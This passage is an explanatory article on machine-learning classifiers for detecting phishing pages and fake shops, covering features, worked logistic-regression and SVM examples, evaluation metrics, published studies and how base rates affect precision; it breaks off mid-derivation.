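# Machine-learning detection of fake websites and phishing pages: what classifiers achieve and where they fail

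## What a fake website is and how a classifier judges one

A fake website is a site built to deceive its visitors, usually to get their passwords, card details or money. To detect such sites automatically with machine learning, researchers collect examples of fake and legitimate pages, and a program called a classifier learns which measurable properties separate the two. It can then judge a page that nobody has reported yet, and a browser can use the result to warn people before they type anything in. The main reason to automate detection is the volume of fraud. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, observed almost a million phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025, according to *PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025).

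Most of the research concerns phishing pages, which pretend to act for a trusted party so that visitors hand over passwords, money or data. Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, in *Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages*, which describes the classifier they built at Google, define a phishing page fairly broadly. Their definition covers any page that claims, without permission, to act for a third party and so confuses visitors into doing something they would do only for the real one. The usual case is a fake bank login, but a page that shows a trusted company's logo and asks the visitor to download an unknown program also counts.

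### Spoof sites and concocted sites

*Detecting Fake Websites* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes two kinds of site that defraud web users. A spoof site copies an existing organisation's site. A concocted site belongs to an invented business, such as a shop that never ships its goods or an escrow service that keeps the money.

The FBI's *Threat Actors Spoofing FIFA Websites in Advance of the 2026 World Cup* (2026) lists more than thirty website addresses that imitate FIFA's. Some contain a small misspelling, some replace ".com" with an unusual ending such as ".pink", and others add a word such as "jobs" or "tickets". The sites' operators wanted personal data or payment for nonexistent tickets.

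Malwarebytes' *Inside a network of 20,000+ fake shops* (2026) illustrates concocted sites. The security company found more than 20,000 shop addresses whose storefronts used two basic designs under different shop names. The fraud works even if none of those names belongs to a real retailer.

The difference matters because a spoof site imitates a real one. A brand-comparison detector can recognise that a page looks like FIFA's, look up FIFA's real address, and raise an alarm if the page's address is different. It needs a list of brands and their true addresses, but no collection of phishing pages to learn from. This method doesn't work on a concocted site, which has no original to compare it with. Bitaab, Cho and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Beyond Phish* about fraudulent shops, which imitate the general experience of online shopping and need not resemble any particular brand.

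Fraudsters often produce concocted sites in bulk, reusing text, staff photographs and page templates, so a new fake may closely resemble older fakes even though it resembles no real company's site. Abbasi and colleagues built their detector around this similarity. They also point out that clumsy writing is a better clue to concocted sites than to spoofs, because a spoof copies its text from the genuine site.

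The categories overlap and have unclear boundaries. Malwarebytes' *More than 100,000 fake stores are out to steal your card details* (2026) describes a network of shops that copied the catalogues and branding of real retailers, so a fake shop can also be a spoof. *Consumers warned about ghost stores imitating Australian businesses*, a notice from Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, describes online shops that allegedly posed as local boutiques holding closing-down sales and then sent low-quality goods from overseas. Whoever labels examples for a classifier has to decide whether a shop that misrepresents itself but does deliver goods counts as fake.

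### Blocklists and classifiers

The older defence is the blocklist, a list of known fraudulent addresses that a browser checks whenever a user opens a page. Typically, a user reports a page and a reviewer confirms the report before the address is added. This review keeps mistakes rare, but it takes time, and the page goes on collecting passwords in the meantime. If a fraudster puts an identical copy of a listed page at a new address, a browser using a plain blocklist shows no warning.

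A classifier examines the page itself, or at least its address, so it can flag a copy that nobody has reported. It may also mistakenly flag a legitimate page that shares properties with fraudulent ones. Some early classifiers consisted of a handful of rules that experts wrote. A learning classifier derives its rules, or the weight to give each clue, from labelled examples.

In practice, blocklists and classifiers work together. Some tools check a blocklist first and run a classifier only on addresses it doesn't list. Google's system, as Whittaker and colleagues describe it, uses a classifier to produce most of the blocklist. The system collects suspicious addresses from spam emails and user reports, fetches and scores each page, and adds high-scoring pages to the list that browsers check.

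### What a classifier measures

A classifier judges a page by its features, which are measurable properties that some authors call "fraud cues". The table gives two features from each of the usual sources, drawn from papers by Abbasi and colleagues, Whittaker and colleagues, and Bitaab and colleagues.

| Source | Two features | What the site's owner controls |
|---|---|---|
| Address | A bare numerical address in place of a domain name; the number of parts before the domain name | Nearly everything, though only part of the address on a free host or a hacked site |
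| Page text | Spelling mistakes; average sentence length | Everything |
| Code | Presence of a password field; number of scripts | Everything, as long as the page still works |
| Images | File name and size; how often each colour occurs | Everything |
| Links | Share of links that lead to other domains; number of links from other sites | Outgoing links, but not most incoming ones |
| Hosting | Country of the server; network the server belongs to | The choice of provider, but not what the records show about it |
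| Registration | Age of the domain; length of the registration period | The length, by paying for it; the age only by waiting or by taking over an old domain |

The last column matters because a fraudster can change whatever the owner controls. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, group features by how long they would take to change. They estimate hours to days for most properties of the address and the page code, days to weeks for registration length, and weeks to months for domain age and visitor traffic. They based these estimates on how long phishing campaigns last, not on timings of real fraudsters. The ordering is still plausible, because a fraudster can edit a page's text in minutes but has to wait for a newly registered domain to age.

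A site's owner picks the hosting provider, but the records that connect the domain name to a server have to be accurate, or victims' browsers will not find the page. For shops, the merchant ID is another clue. Payment companies assign one to each seller, who cannot choose or alter it, although one operation can hold several. *ScamMagnifier* (Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) uses merchant IDs to connect shops that otherwise look unrelated.

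The features that are hardest to fake are also hard to obtain. Dalton and colleagues leave hosting features out of their dataset because looking them up takes too long for a tool that must answer within a few hundred milliseconds. In *Beyond Classification Accuracy*, Karasawa, Takeshige and colleagues (2026) report that when they were looking for fake Japanese shops, they could not retrieve registration records reliably and entries were often missing.

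Features also go out of date. In 2010, Abbasi and colleagues could treat the lack of an encrypted (HTTPS) connection as a sign of fraud because fake sites rarely had one. Certificates for these connections are now free, and Allagan and colleagues list them among the things a fraudster can set up within a day.

### One page through a logistic regression

Logistic regression, which Google's system used, is one of the simplest learning classifiers. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

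Suppose a phishing page imitates an invented bank, Northbank, at `www.northbank.secure.verify.account-check.example/login`. The domain is `account-check.example`, and its owner can choose everything in front of it, including the bank's name. The classifier in this example uses five features with invented weights. Each feature ranges from 0 to 1, and yes-or-no features take the value 1 for yes.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
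|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value, the same for every page | | | −4.0 |
| More than three parts before the domain | 1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| "login" in the path | 1 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Password field | 1 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Share of links that lead to other domains | 0.8 | +2.5 | +2.0 |
| Age of the domain (1 = ten years or more) | 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.3 |
| Sum | | | +2.0 |

The sum is the log-odds, meaning the natural logarithm of the odds that the page is phishing. Log-odds of 0 correspond to even odds. To turn log-odds *L* into a score, the program computes

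score = e^*L* / (1 + e^*L*)

where e is about 2.718. For this page e² is about 7.4, so the odds are 7.4 to 1 and the score is 7.4 / 8.4, or 0.88. With a threshold of 0.5, above which the classifier calls a page fraudulent, this page sets off a warning.

Northbank's real login page also has a password field and "login" in its path, but its address is short, only a tenth of its links lead to other sites, and its domain is more than ten years old. Its sum is −4.0 + 0.8 + 1.5 + 0.25 − 3.0 = −4.45, which gives a score of about 0.01. The score depends on all the features together. The password field multiplies the odds that a page is fake by about 4.5 in both cases, but on the real page the domain's age far outweighs it.

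Training sets the weights. The program starts with arbitrary weights, scores a labeled page, and compares the score with the label (1 for phishing, 0 for legitimate). It then changes each weight by the product of a small step size, the error, and the feature's value. The fake Northbank page scored 0.88 and should have scored 1, so the error is 0.12. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on the password field rises from 1.5 to 1.512. After many such corrections, features that are common on phishing pages and rare elsewhere end up with large positive weights. Google's version had over a million possible features, most of them single words in addresses or page text, and kept only those that helped.

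A plain weighted sum gives a password field the same weight on a new domain as on an old one, although a password field on a new domain may be far more suspicious than either feature alone. Other classifiers can account for such combinations. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, each of which is a branching series of tests on the features. A neural network passes the features through several layers of weighted sums. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Each classifier still turns the features into a number and compares it with a threshold.

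### Counting the errors

A classifier could in principle memorise the pages it learns from, so its results on those pages are weak evidence of its value. Researchers therefore divide their labelled pages into a training set, from which the classifier learns, and a test set, which they hold back until training is over. If they split the pages at random, near-identical pages from one fraud campaign can land in both sets, and the classifier can then get some test pages right by recognising old ones. Overlap or close similarity between training and test pages that inflates the results is called leakage. Dalton and colleagues train on earlier pages and test on later ones, and they also delete test pages that closely resemble any training page. Whittaker and colleagues also include a test on the most recent pages, which is closer to the real job of judging pages that did not exist when training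 ended.

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 pages, of which 100 are phishing, and the classifier uses a threshold of 0.5.

| | Classifier flags the page | Classifier passes the page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing page | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Legitimate page | 18 (false positives) | 882 (true negatives) | 900 |

All the usual measures come from these four counts:

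- Accuracy is the share of all pages that the classifier gets right: (90 + 882) / 1,000, or 97.2%.
- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of phishing pages that it catches: 90 / 100, or 90%. Many papers say "detection rate".
- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate pages that it wrongly flags: 18 / 900, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged pages that really are phishing: 90 / 108, or 83.3%.
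- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of phishing pages among all the pages examined: 100 / 1,000, or 10%.

People easily confuse recall, the share of phishing pages that the classifier flags, with precision, the share of flagged pages that are phishing. The false positive rate also differs from the chance that a given alarm is false. Here the classifier flags 2% of legitimate pages, but 18 of its 108 alarms, or about 17%, are false. That share grows as phishing pages become rarer, even if the classifier does not change.

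The threshold is a choice, and it moves nearly all of these figures. The next table applies three thresholds to the same 1,000 pages.

| Threshold | Phishing pages caught | Legitimate pages flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97 | 90 | 97% | 10% | 51.9% | 90.7% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 18 | 90% | 2% | 83.3% | 97.2% |
| 0.9 | 70 | 3 | 70% | 0.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% |

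A low threshold catches almost every phishing page, but nearly half the alarms are false. At a threshold of 0.9, there are almost no false alarms, but the classifier misses 30 phishing pages. The fake Northbank page, which scored 0.88, would be one of them. Accuracy barely changes between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, although a user would notice the difference.

The best threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person reviews every flagged page, a few dozen false alarms may be tolerable. A browser that blocks pages outright needs far fewer, because users who keep seeing false warnings learn to ignore them. Google's designers therefore put precision ahead of recall and had a person review popular pages before blocking them, regardless of their score.

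Because the threshold is adjustable, many papers also report a measure that does not depend on it, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen phishing page scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The F1 score, also common, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold. In the example, it is 0.87 at a threshold of 0.5.

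## Laboratory tests of classifiers trained on addresses, text and page code

### Early toolbars and CANTINA

In *Phinding Phish*, Cranor, Egelman and colleagues (2006) tested ten tools that warned people about suspicious sites. Two were filters that came with a browser, and the rest were toolbars that people could install. For their largest experiment, they collected 100 phishing pages from PhishTank, a site where volunteers report phishing, and tested each page within six hours of the report. They also tested 510 legitimate pages.

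SpoofGuard, which relied entirely on hand-written rules about addresses, links, images and password fields, caught 91% of the phishing pages. But it flagged 38% of the legitimate pages and could not classify another 45%. The other nine tools appear to have relied at least partly on blocklists. They wrongly flagged at most about 1% of legitimate pages and caught between 0% and 83% of phishing pages. Google's toolbar caught 70% of the phishing pages at first and 84% of those still online a day later, partly because its blocklist had grown to include more of them.

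*CANTINA* (Zhang, Hong and Cranor, 2007) describes a program of the same name, designed to catch new phishing pages with fewer false alarms. The program picks out the five words that best characterise a page using TF-IDF, a standard weighting that favours words that are frequent on the page but rare in general English. It then searches Google for those words and labels the page legitimate if the page's domain is among the top 30 results. For eBay's login page, the five words were "eBay", "user", "sign", "help" and "forgot". A phishing copy produced the same five words, but the search returned eBay's domain and not the copy's.

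This simple version caught 94% of 100 phishing pages and wrongly flagged 30% of 100 legitimate ones. Adding the page's domain name to the search cut false alarms to 10% but also cut recall to 67%, because many phishing domains were meaningless strings for which Google found nothing, and the program didn't treat an empty result as suspicious. Once it did, recall rose to 97% and the false-alarm rate stayed at 10%.

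The full version of CANTINA combined the search with seven simple checks, such as whether the domain was less than a year old. Zhang and colleagues weighted the search and each check by its recall minus its false positive rate on a separate set of pages. The search, with 99% recall and 10% false positives, got the largest weight. In the final comparison, the search alone caught 97% of phishing pages and flagged 6% of legitimate ones, while the full version caught 89% and flagged 1%.

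They also ran CANTINA for a week on every link in four colleagues' email. Of 2,519 working links, only 19 led to phishing pages. The full version caught 17 of them but also flagged 3% of the 2,100 legitimate links, or about 63 false alarms. The search alone flagged 98% of the links to spam sites, which sold things but were not phishing. It seems to have flagged these sites because Google ranked them poorly, and it could flag a new, legitimate shop for the same reason.

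### How AZProtect learns from earlier fakes

CANTINA looks for the original of a copied page, and Cranor and colleagues counted a page as phishing only if it imitated a known brand, so neither covered concocted sites. Abbasi and colleagues wanted one classifier for both spoof and concocted sites. They based their system, AZProtect, on statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule learned from examples will work on new cases.

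The researchers collected 1,000 legitimate, spoof and concocted sites over three months, containing nearly 200,000 pages, and extracted more than 600,000 candidate features. They selected features by information gain, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. If half the sites are fake, the uncertainty is one bit. A feature that appears on every fake site and no legitimate one then has a gain of one bit, while a feature equally common on both has a gain of zero. They kept about 6,000 features, including 2,500 from page text, 1,500 from addresses and link text, and 1,000 from page code. Some were quite specific to their time. For instance, concocted bank sites rarely mentioned the US deposit insurer, and sentences on concocted sites were two to three times as long as on legitimate ones.

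#### The maximum margin

AZProtect's classifier is a support vector machine. It treats each page as a point in space, with one axis per feature, and finds the boundary with the widest gap, or margin, between legitimate and fake pages. With only two features, for example, the legitimate page nearest to the fakes might be at (1, 1) and the fake nearest to the legitimate pages at (3, 3). A vertical line at *x* = 1.5 separates them but passes only 0.5 from the legitimate page, so a slightly different legitimate page could fall on the wrong side. The line *x* + *y* = 4 runs midway between the two points, about 1.4 from each. No other line leaves a larger margin, so the support vector machine uses this one.

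With more features the boundary is a hyperplane, **w** · **x** + *b* = 0, where **w** holds one weight per feature. If each training page **x**ᵢ has a label *y*ᵢ of +1 or −1, training looks for the shortest **w** that satisfies

*y*ᵢ(**w** · **x**ᵢ + *b*) ≥ 1 for every page.

The margin is then 2/‖**w**‖, so a shorter **w** means a wider margin. In the example, **w** = (0.5, 0.5) and *b* = −2, which gives a margin of 2.83. Real data can rarely be separated this cleanly, so practical versions let some training pages fall on the wrong side but penalize them.

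Only the pages nearest the boundary, called support vectors, determine where it lies. The classifier classifies a new page by computing a weighted sum of the page's similarities to the support vectors. In the basic version, similarity is the inner product of two pages' features. Designers can replace the inner product with another similarity function, called a kernel, that reflects what they know about the problem.

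#### A kernel for mass-produced sites

Abbasi and colleagues designed their kernel to exploit fraudsters' reuse of old material. It compares pages through their resemblance to known sites, as follows:

1. The program compares a page with every page of one training site. Each comparison gives a score from 0 to 1. Half of the score depends on the 6,000 features and half on the pages' positions in their sites, meaning their folder depth and their numbers of incoming and outgoing links.
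2. It records the average and the maximum of these scores.
3. It repeats this for all 1,000 training sites, which gives the page a list of 1,000 averages and a list of 1,000 maximums.
4. To compare two pages, it takes the inner product of their lists of averages, scaled for the lists' sizes, and adds the same quantity for their lists of maximums.

In *A Statistical Learning Based System for Fake Website Detection*, Abbasi, Zhang and Chen (2013) explain that a page's average similarity to the pages of a known fake site is meant to capture a shared style, and its maximum similarity is meant to capture copied content. A page that copies one page of an old fake may have a low average similarity to that site but will have a high maximum.

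The 2010 paper gives an example with a genuine Bank of America page and a spoof of a bank login page.

| Training site | Genuine page: average / maximum | Spoof page: average / maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America (legitimate) | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.31 / 0.39 |
| Citibank (legitimate) | 0.39 / 0.58 | 0.25 / 0.39 |
| PayPal spoof | 0.32 / 0.38 | 0.52 / 0.56 |
| eBay spoof | 0.26 / 0.30 | 0.51 / 0.58 |

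The spoof resembles spoofs of other companies more than it resembles the real bank sites, mainly because of its links and its position deep in a folder structure. With these four sites, the kernel value for the two pages is about 1.70, compared with 2 for two pages with identical lists. The real system does this with all 1,000 sites, classifies each page of a website separately, and labels the website fake if a large enough share of its pages look fake.

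#### What the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bound promises

The theoretical argument for this approach rests on a result by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which limits how much worse a classifier can do on new cases than on its training examples. With probability 1 − *η*,

true error ≤ training error + √[ (*h*(ln(2*n*/*h*) + 1) − ln(*η*/4)) / *n* ]

where *n* is the number of training examples and *h*, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the family can separate in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, *h* is 3. A line can split three points any way you like, unless they are in a row, but no arrangement of four points allows every split. A very flexible family can fit almost any training set, so a low training error is then weak evidence. A wide margin limits flexibility even when there are thousands of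 features, which is why the theory favours it.

The bound is usually loose. Taking invented values of 50 for *h*, 0.05 for *η* and 1,000 training examples, the square root is about 0.49, so a classifier with no training errors could still be wrong on nearly half of new cases. With 100,000 examples, the square root falls to about 0.07. These examples suggest that the bound is more useful as a reason to prefer simple boundaries than as a forecast of AZProtect's accuracy.

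A more basic problem is that the bound applies only when the training examples and future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. If fraudsters notice that their sites are getting caught and redesign them, the new sites come from a different distribution, and the bound doesn't apply to them. Abbasi and colleagues recognised that fake sites keep changing and proposed retraining the classifier on newer examples. They report that retraining improved its accuracy in follow-up experiments, but they left out the figures for lack of space.

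### AZProtect against seven other tools

The main experiment used 900 websites that were not in the training set: 200 legitimate, 350 concocted and 350 spoof. The spoofs came from PhishTank and the Anti-Phishing Working Group, and the concocted sites came from two volunteer databases of fraudulent businesses. Over three weeks, Abbasi and colleagues ran AZProtect and seven other tools on the sites at the same time. They helped the other tools somewhat by choosing, after the fact, the settings that gave each tool its best results.

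| Tool | Overall accuracy | Legitimate sites passed | Concocted sites caught | Spoof sites caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZProtect | 92.56% | 96.5% | 86.57% | 96.29% |
| Netcraft | 83.00% | 99.0% | 70.29% | 86.57% |
| SpoofGuard | 70.00% | 90.5% | 51.71% | 76.57% |
| Internet Explorer filter | 55.33% | 100% | 9.71% | 75.43% |
| Firefox filter (FirePhish) | 54.89% | 100% | 6.86% | 77.14% |
| Sitehound | 47.33% | 100% | 41.43% | 23.14% |
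| eBay Account Guard | 44.89% | 100% | 3.14% | 55.14% |
| EarthLink | 42.67% | 99.5% | 8.57% | 44.29% |

AZProtect caught the most fakes of both kinds, and its lead was widest on concocted sites, such as shops or escrow services that never deliver. The filters in the two most popular browsers of the time caught fewer than 10% of these sites, partly because they worked from blocklists of phishing pages and weren't designed to find them.

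The overall accuracy figures can mislead because 700 of the 900 sites were fake. A program that called every site fake would have scored 77.8%, higher than every tool in the table except AZProtect and Netcraft. The browser filters scored poorly but flagged no legitimate sites. AZProtect wrongly flagged seven of the 200 legitimate sites, an error rate that is a much bigger problem when fake sites are rare.

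Most of AZProtect's improvement over existing tools seems to have come from learning from thousands of features, and the choice of learning method mattered less. Abbasi and colleagues trained six other kinds of classifier on the same 1,000 sites and features. A support vector machine with an ordinary linear kernel reached 90.78% accuracy, so AZProtect's theory-based kernel added less than two percentage points, or 16 sites out of 900. Logistic regression reached 89.0%, six points above Netcraft, the best of the other tools. A decision tree reached 88.8% and caught slightly more concocted sites than AZProtect did. The test also suited a system that learns from old fakes, because the training fakes came from the same kinds of databases as the test fakes.

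### Later feature classifiers

Later researchers mostly still trained classifiers on many features, but changed the features and the learning method. Marchal, Saari and colleagues (2015), in *Know Your Phish*, chose 212 features based partly on what a phisher can control. Many of these features measure whether different parts of a page use the same words, including parts the phisher can't write freely, such as the page's domain and the addresses of the real company's pages it links to.

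For this they used the Hellinger distance between two lists of words. If *P* and *Q* give each word's share of its list, the squared distance is

*H*² = ½ Σ (√*P* − √*Q*)²

The squared distance is 0 if the lists match and 1 if they have no words in common. For example, if the login page of the invented bank Northbank has only "Northbank" and "login" in its title, and the only word in the real domain is "northbank", the squared distance between title and domain is about 0.29. The phishing copy at `account-check.example` has the same title, but its domain shares no words with the title, so the squared distance is 1.

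Marchal and colleagues trained their classifier on 5,567 pages from July and early August 2015 and tested it on pages from later weeks. It caught 95.8% of the phishing pages and wrongly flagged 0.05% of the English-language legitimate ones. These are strong results for such a small training set, but a gap of a few weeks gives phishers little time to change their methods. Precision fell from 99.1% in cross-validation on the training pages to 95.6% in the later test, even though the false positive rate also fell, because the later test had about 85 legitimate pages for every phishing page and the training set had only about four.

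Reported accuracies for feature classifiers were still in the high nineties in 2026, often on much smaller and more balanced datasets. *Explainable Machine Learning for Phishing Detection on Heterogeneous Datasets with MCP-Enabled Deployment* (Dora, Tetarave and colleagues, 2026) compares many classifiers on four datasets, using the same 23 features throughout. The best and most consistent feature classifier was CatBoost, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

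| Source of the phishing examples | Legitimate / phishing examples | CatBoost accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UCI, a public benchmark | 3,019 / 2,830 | 95.57% |
| OpenPhish, a feed of reported phishing addresses | 1,811 / 1,884 | 99.65% |
| Addresses generated with phishing tools | 2,446 / 2,010 | 97.96% |
| Addresses generated with a script from an AI model | 2,446 / 3,200 | 99.98% |

The near-perfect score on the AI-generated addresses is the least informative of the four. Dora and colleagues found that no single feature had much influence on CatBoost's decisions on this dataset, and concluded that the two classes were already well separated. A script that generates addresses from fixed rules leaves regular patterns, which a classifier can learn without learning how real phishers behave. The OpenPhish score also calls for some caution. In a logistic regression on that dataset, eight of the 23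 features had a weight of zero, and most of those eight describe page code. The classifier may have relied mainly on addresses and reputation and made little use of the pages themselves.

Dora and colleagues removed nearly half of the UCI dataset's 11,055 entries as duplicates. Duplicates can leak from the training data into the test data, so their 95.57% is probably more trustworthy than a slightly higher figure from the full dataset. Logistic regression reached 91.96% on the cleaned data, so two decades of better learning methods added about four points.

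Dora and colleagues also tested language models of the BERT family, which read text directly, without hand-made features. The best, DistilBERT, averaged 99.78% across the four datasets, against 95.0% for CatBoost in the same comparison. That average includes the artificial addresses, so it has the same weakness.

### Fake shops

Fake shops are harder to study than phishing pages, partly because reliable examples are hard to get. Several large public feeds list phishing pages, but when Bitaab and colleagues began work on *Beyond Phish*, they found no up-to-date public dataset of fraudulent shops. They turned to r/Scams, a Reddit forum where people ask whether a site is genuine, and collected 9,114 sites that were still online, using posts from December 2018 to October 2021.

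A language model then labelled each comment under a post as positive or negative, and a site counted as fraudulent if it had more negative comments than positive ones. This method is crude, but when three security experts checked 2,000 of the sites by hand, their majority verdict differed from the automatic label for only 1.86% of them. The final collection had 6,127 fraudulent sites. About 60% were shops, 21% claimed to sell pets, and the rest included fake charities, investment schemes and delivery companies.

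Bitaab and colleagues looked for patterns in these sites and chose 18 features. Several concern social media, including the numbers of followers and likes. Among the fraudulent sites, 81% had no link to a social media account, compared with 34% of legitimate sites. Another 17% of the fraudulent sites had a useless link, such as one to a login page. Other features cover the domain's age (two years on average for fraudulent sites and 13 for legitimate ones), the registrar and the server's country. They left out discounts, which earlier studies had relied on, because newer fake shops were charging ordinary prices.

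The researchers tried four learning methods. In the laboratory test, a neural network caught 87.14% of the fraudulent sites and wrongly flagged 1.68% of legitimate ones. XGBoost caught more (91.92%) with slightly more false alarms (1.84%). The phishing detector CANTINA+ did much worse, even after training on the same sites, catching 79.72% and wrongly flagging 22.22%. A classifier that used only the words on the page caught 69.07%. The text of a fake shop appears to be less useful for detecting it than its domain record and lack of social media presence.

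The result depended on how the data was divided. A second laboratory test used 80% of each type of fraud for training and the rest for testing. The share of fake shops that the neural network caught fell to 61.47%, and false alarms fell to 0.78%.

All the fraudulent sites came from Reddit, but four-fifths of the legitimate ones came from the security company Palo Alto Networks, which had gathered them over ten years, partly by popularity. A classifier could therefore do well on this collection by learning to tell established businesses from obscure ones, which is another reason to be careful with the laboratory figures. The company had added some newly registered legitimate sites to reduce this problem, but it is unclear how much these helped.

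Bitaab and colleagues went on to test the neural network on sites from outside the training collection, which few studies of this kind do.

| Sites | Who decided which were fraudulent | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,223 sites posted on r/Scams over 14 months | Reddit users | 98.34% | 1.34% |
| 24,036 sites from Palo Alto Networks | The company's researchers | 94.88% | 2.46% |
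| Sites ranked 10,000 to 20,000 by popularity | Three experts, who checked only the flagged sites | Not measured | 1.21% |
| 2,229 suspected scam sites | A large financial organisation, from transaction records | 84.3% | Not measured |

The Reddit result looks best but is probably the weakest evidence. A program posted the classifier's verdict under each new question, users clicked to agree or disagree, and the majority's answer counted as the truth. People who have just read a confident verdict may go along with it, especially if they know nothing else about the shop. And because most of the sites were fraudulent, always answering "scam" would have been right 87% of the time.

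The last test is the most interesting because the financial organisation judged sites by suspicious payments, not by how they looked. The test also used sites about ten months newer than the training data. Bitaab and colleagues suggest that recall may have been lower because fake shops had changed in the meantime, or because the organisation had listed some sites for money laundering, which the classifier was not meant to find. We can't determine from this test which explanation is right. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that fake shops show little change over time, but I would not put much weight on that claim given this result.

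Kotzias, Roundy and colleagues (2023), in *Scamdog Millionaire*, used a broader definition of a scam shop, which includes shops that send nothing, sell cheap replicas as originals, or send a completely different product. They built their set of labelled examples automatically and made it about ten times as large as those in earlier work. The consumer devices they monitored made 6.3 million visits to such shops in seven months.

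Karasawa and colleagues report 92.9% accuracy for a classifier of Japanese fake shops that combines word patterns with features of the address and page code. In a test of only 42 examples, it caught all the fake ones but passed just 62.5% of the legitimate ones. Together, these figures imply that there were 34 fake and eight legitimate examples, and that the classifier wrongly flagged three of the eight. They present these numbers only for reference, because their main interest is finding fake shops in the first place.

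They argue that a classifier is of little use without new sites to check. They built a program that searches Google, classifies the pages it finds, takes frequent words from the pages it judges fake, and combines them with phrases such as "deep discount" for the next round of searches. With fixed search terms, the program found no new sites after the second round, but with updated terms it kept finding them and by the end had reached about 7.6 times as many. That figure counts every site the program reached, not just confirmed fakes. Since the classifier's results also determine the next search terms, its false alarms could lead the program to more legitimate shops.

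### What a curated test can show

All these experiments use collections that researchers assembled and cleaned. With such collections, researchers know the correct labels, can test every tool on the same pages, and can change one part of a system and measure the effect, as Abbasi and colleagues did with their kernels. Zhang and colleagues tested CANTINA on login pages that phishers often copy, very popular pages and a few random ones. They warned that this mixture let them compare tools but not measure any tool's absolute accuracy.

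Even a comparison between tools may not hold for another collection of pages. In September 2006, Cranor and colleagues tested toolbars on phishing pages from emails that people had forwarded to the Anti-Phishing Working Group. Cloudmark's toolbar caught 40% and Google's caught 53%. Two months later, on pages from PhishTank, they caught 68% and 70%. Google's toolbar, or at least its blocklist, had also changed in that time. But Zhang, Egelman and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Phinding Phish*, the conference version of the study, that the source and freshness of the pages can both significantly change the results.

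Small test collections also make error rates uncertain. AZProtect wrongly flagged seven of 200 legitimate sites, or 3.5%, but the true rate for similar sites could plausibly be from about 2% to 7%. The browser filters flagged none of the same 200 sites, but their true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. A browser filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate site in 70 would be unusable, and a test with 200 legitimate sites could miss the problem.

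## How the rarity of fake pages changes what an accuracy figure means

In AZProtect's main test, 700 of the 900 sites were fake. But almost all the pages people open in a browser are legitimate, so a detector that checks every page has few fakes to catch and many chances to raise a false alarm. Recall is measured only on fake pages and the false positive rate only on legitimate ones, so neither changes with the proportion of fakes, as long as the pages of each kind are similar. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, falls as fakes become rarer.

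### Precision from Bayes' rule

Suppose a classifier examines *N* pages, and a share *r* of them, the base rate, is fraudulent. With recall *R*, it flags *R*·*r*·*N* fraudulent pages. With a false positive rate of *F*, it also flags *F*·(1 − *r*)·*N* legitimate ones. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

precision = *R*·*r* / (*R*·*r* + *F*·(1 − *r*))

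This is a case of Bayes' rule, which converts the probability that a fake page is flagged into the probability that a flagged page is fake.

AZProtect caught 640 of the 700 fake sites, so *R* is 0.914, and flagged 7 of the 200 legitimate ones, so *F* is 0.035. The table applies these two rates to 100,000 sites at different base rates. The first row has the same mix of fake and legitimate sites as the test.

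| Base rate | Fakes caught | Legitimate sites flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77.8% | 71,111 | 778 | 98.9% | 92.6% |
| 20% | 18,286 | 2,800 | 86.7% | 95.5% |
| 1% | 914 | 3,465 | 20.9% | 96.4% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 3,497 | 2.5% | 96.5% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 3,500 | 0.3% | 96.5% |

From the first row to the fourth, false alarms rise 4.5-fold, while the number of fakes caught falls almost 800-fold. Precision drops sharply mainly because there are so few fakes to catch. Accuracy rises slightly because AZProtect is better at passing legitimate sites than at catching fake ones. At a base rate of 0.1%, a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

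The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

odds that a flagged page is fake = [*r* / (1 − *r*)] × [*R* / *F*]

For AZProtect, *R*/*F* is about 26, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a site is fake by about 26. If the odds start at 1 to 999, they rise only to about 1 to 38.

AZProtect's actual false positive rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 7%, so its precision at a base rate of 1% could range from 32% down to 12%.

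The rarity of fakes can also change which tool looks best. Netcraft, which came second to AZProtect on accuracy, caught 549 of the 700 fakes and flagged two legitimate sites. Its *R*/*F* is about 78, so at a base rate of 1% its precision would be 44%, twice AZProtect's. The difference between Netcraft's two false alarms and AZProtect's seven could easily be chance, but an accuracy ranking gives that difference almost no weight when most of the test sites are fakes.

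Precision on such a test is also a poor guide to how a detector will perform in practice. SpoofGuard flagged 19 of the 200 legitimate sites, far too many for everyday use, yet 96% of its alarms were correct. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), which concerns datasets that researchers assemble with automatic detectors, makes the general point that a very poor detector can seem perfect if nearly everything in the test is a true case. Its false alarms appear only when it is run on a collection where true cases are less common.

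### How low the false positive rate has to be

A designer can turn the formula around and ask what false positive rate would give a desired precision *p*. Solving for *F* gives

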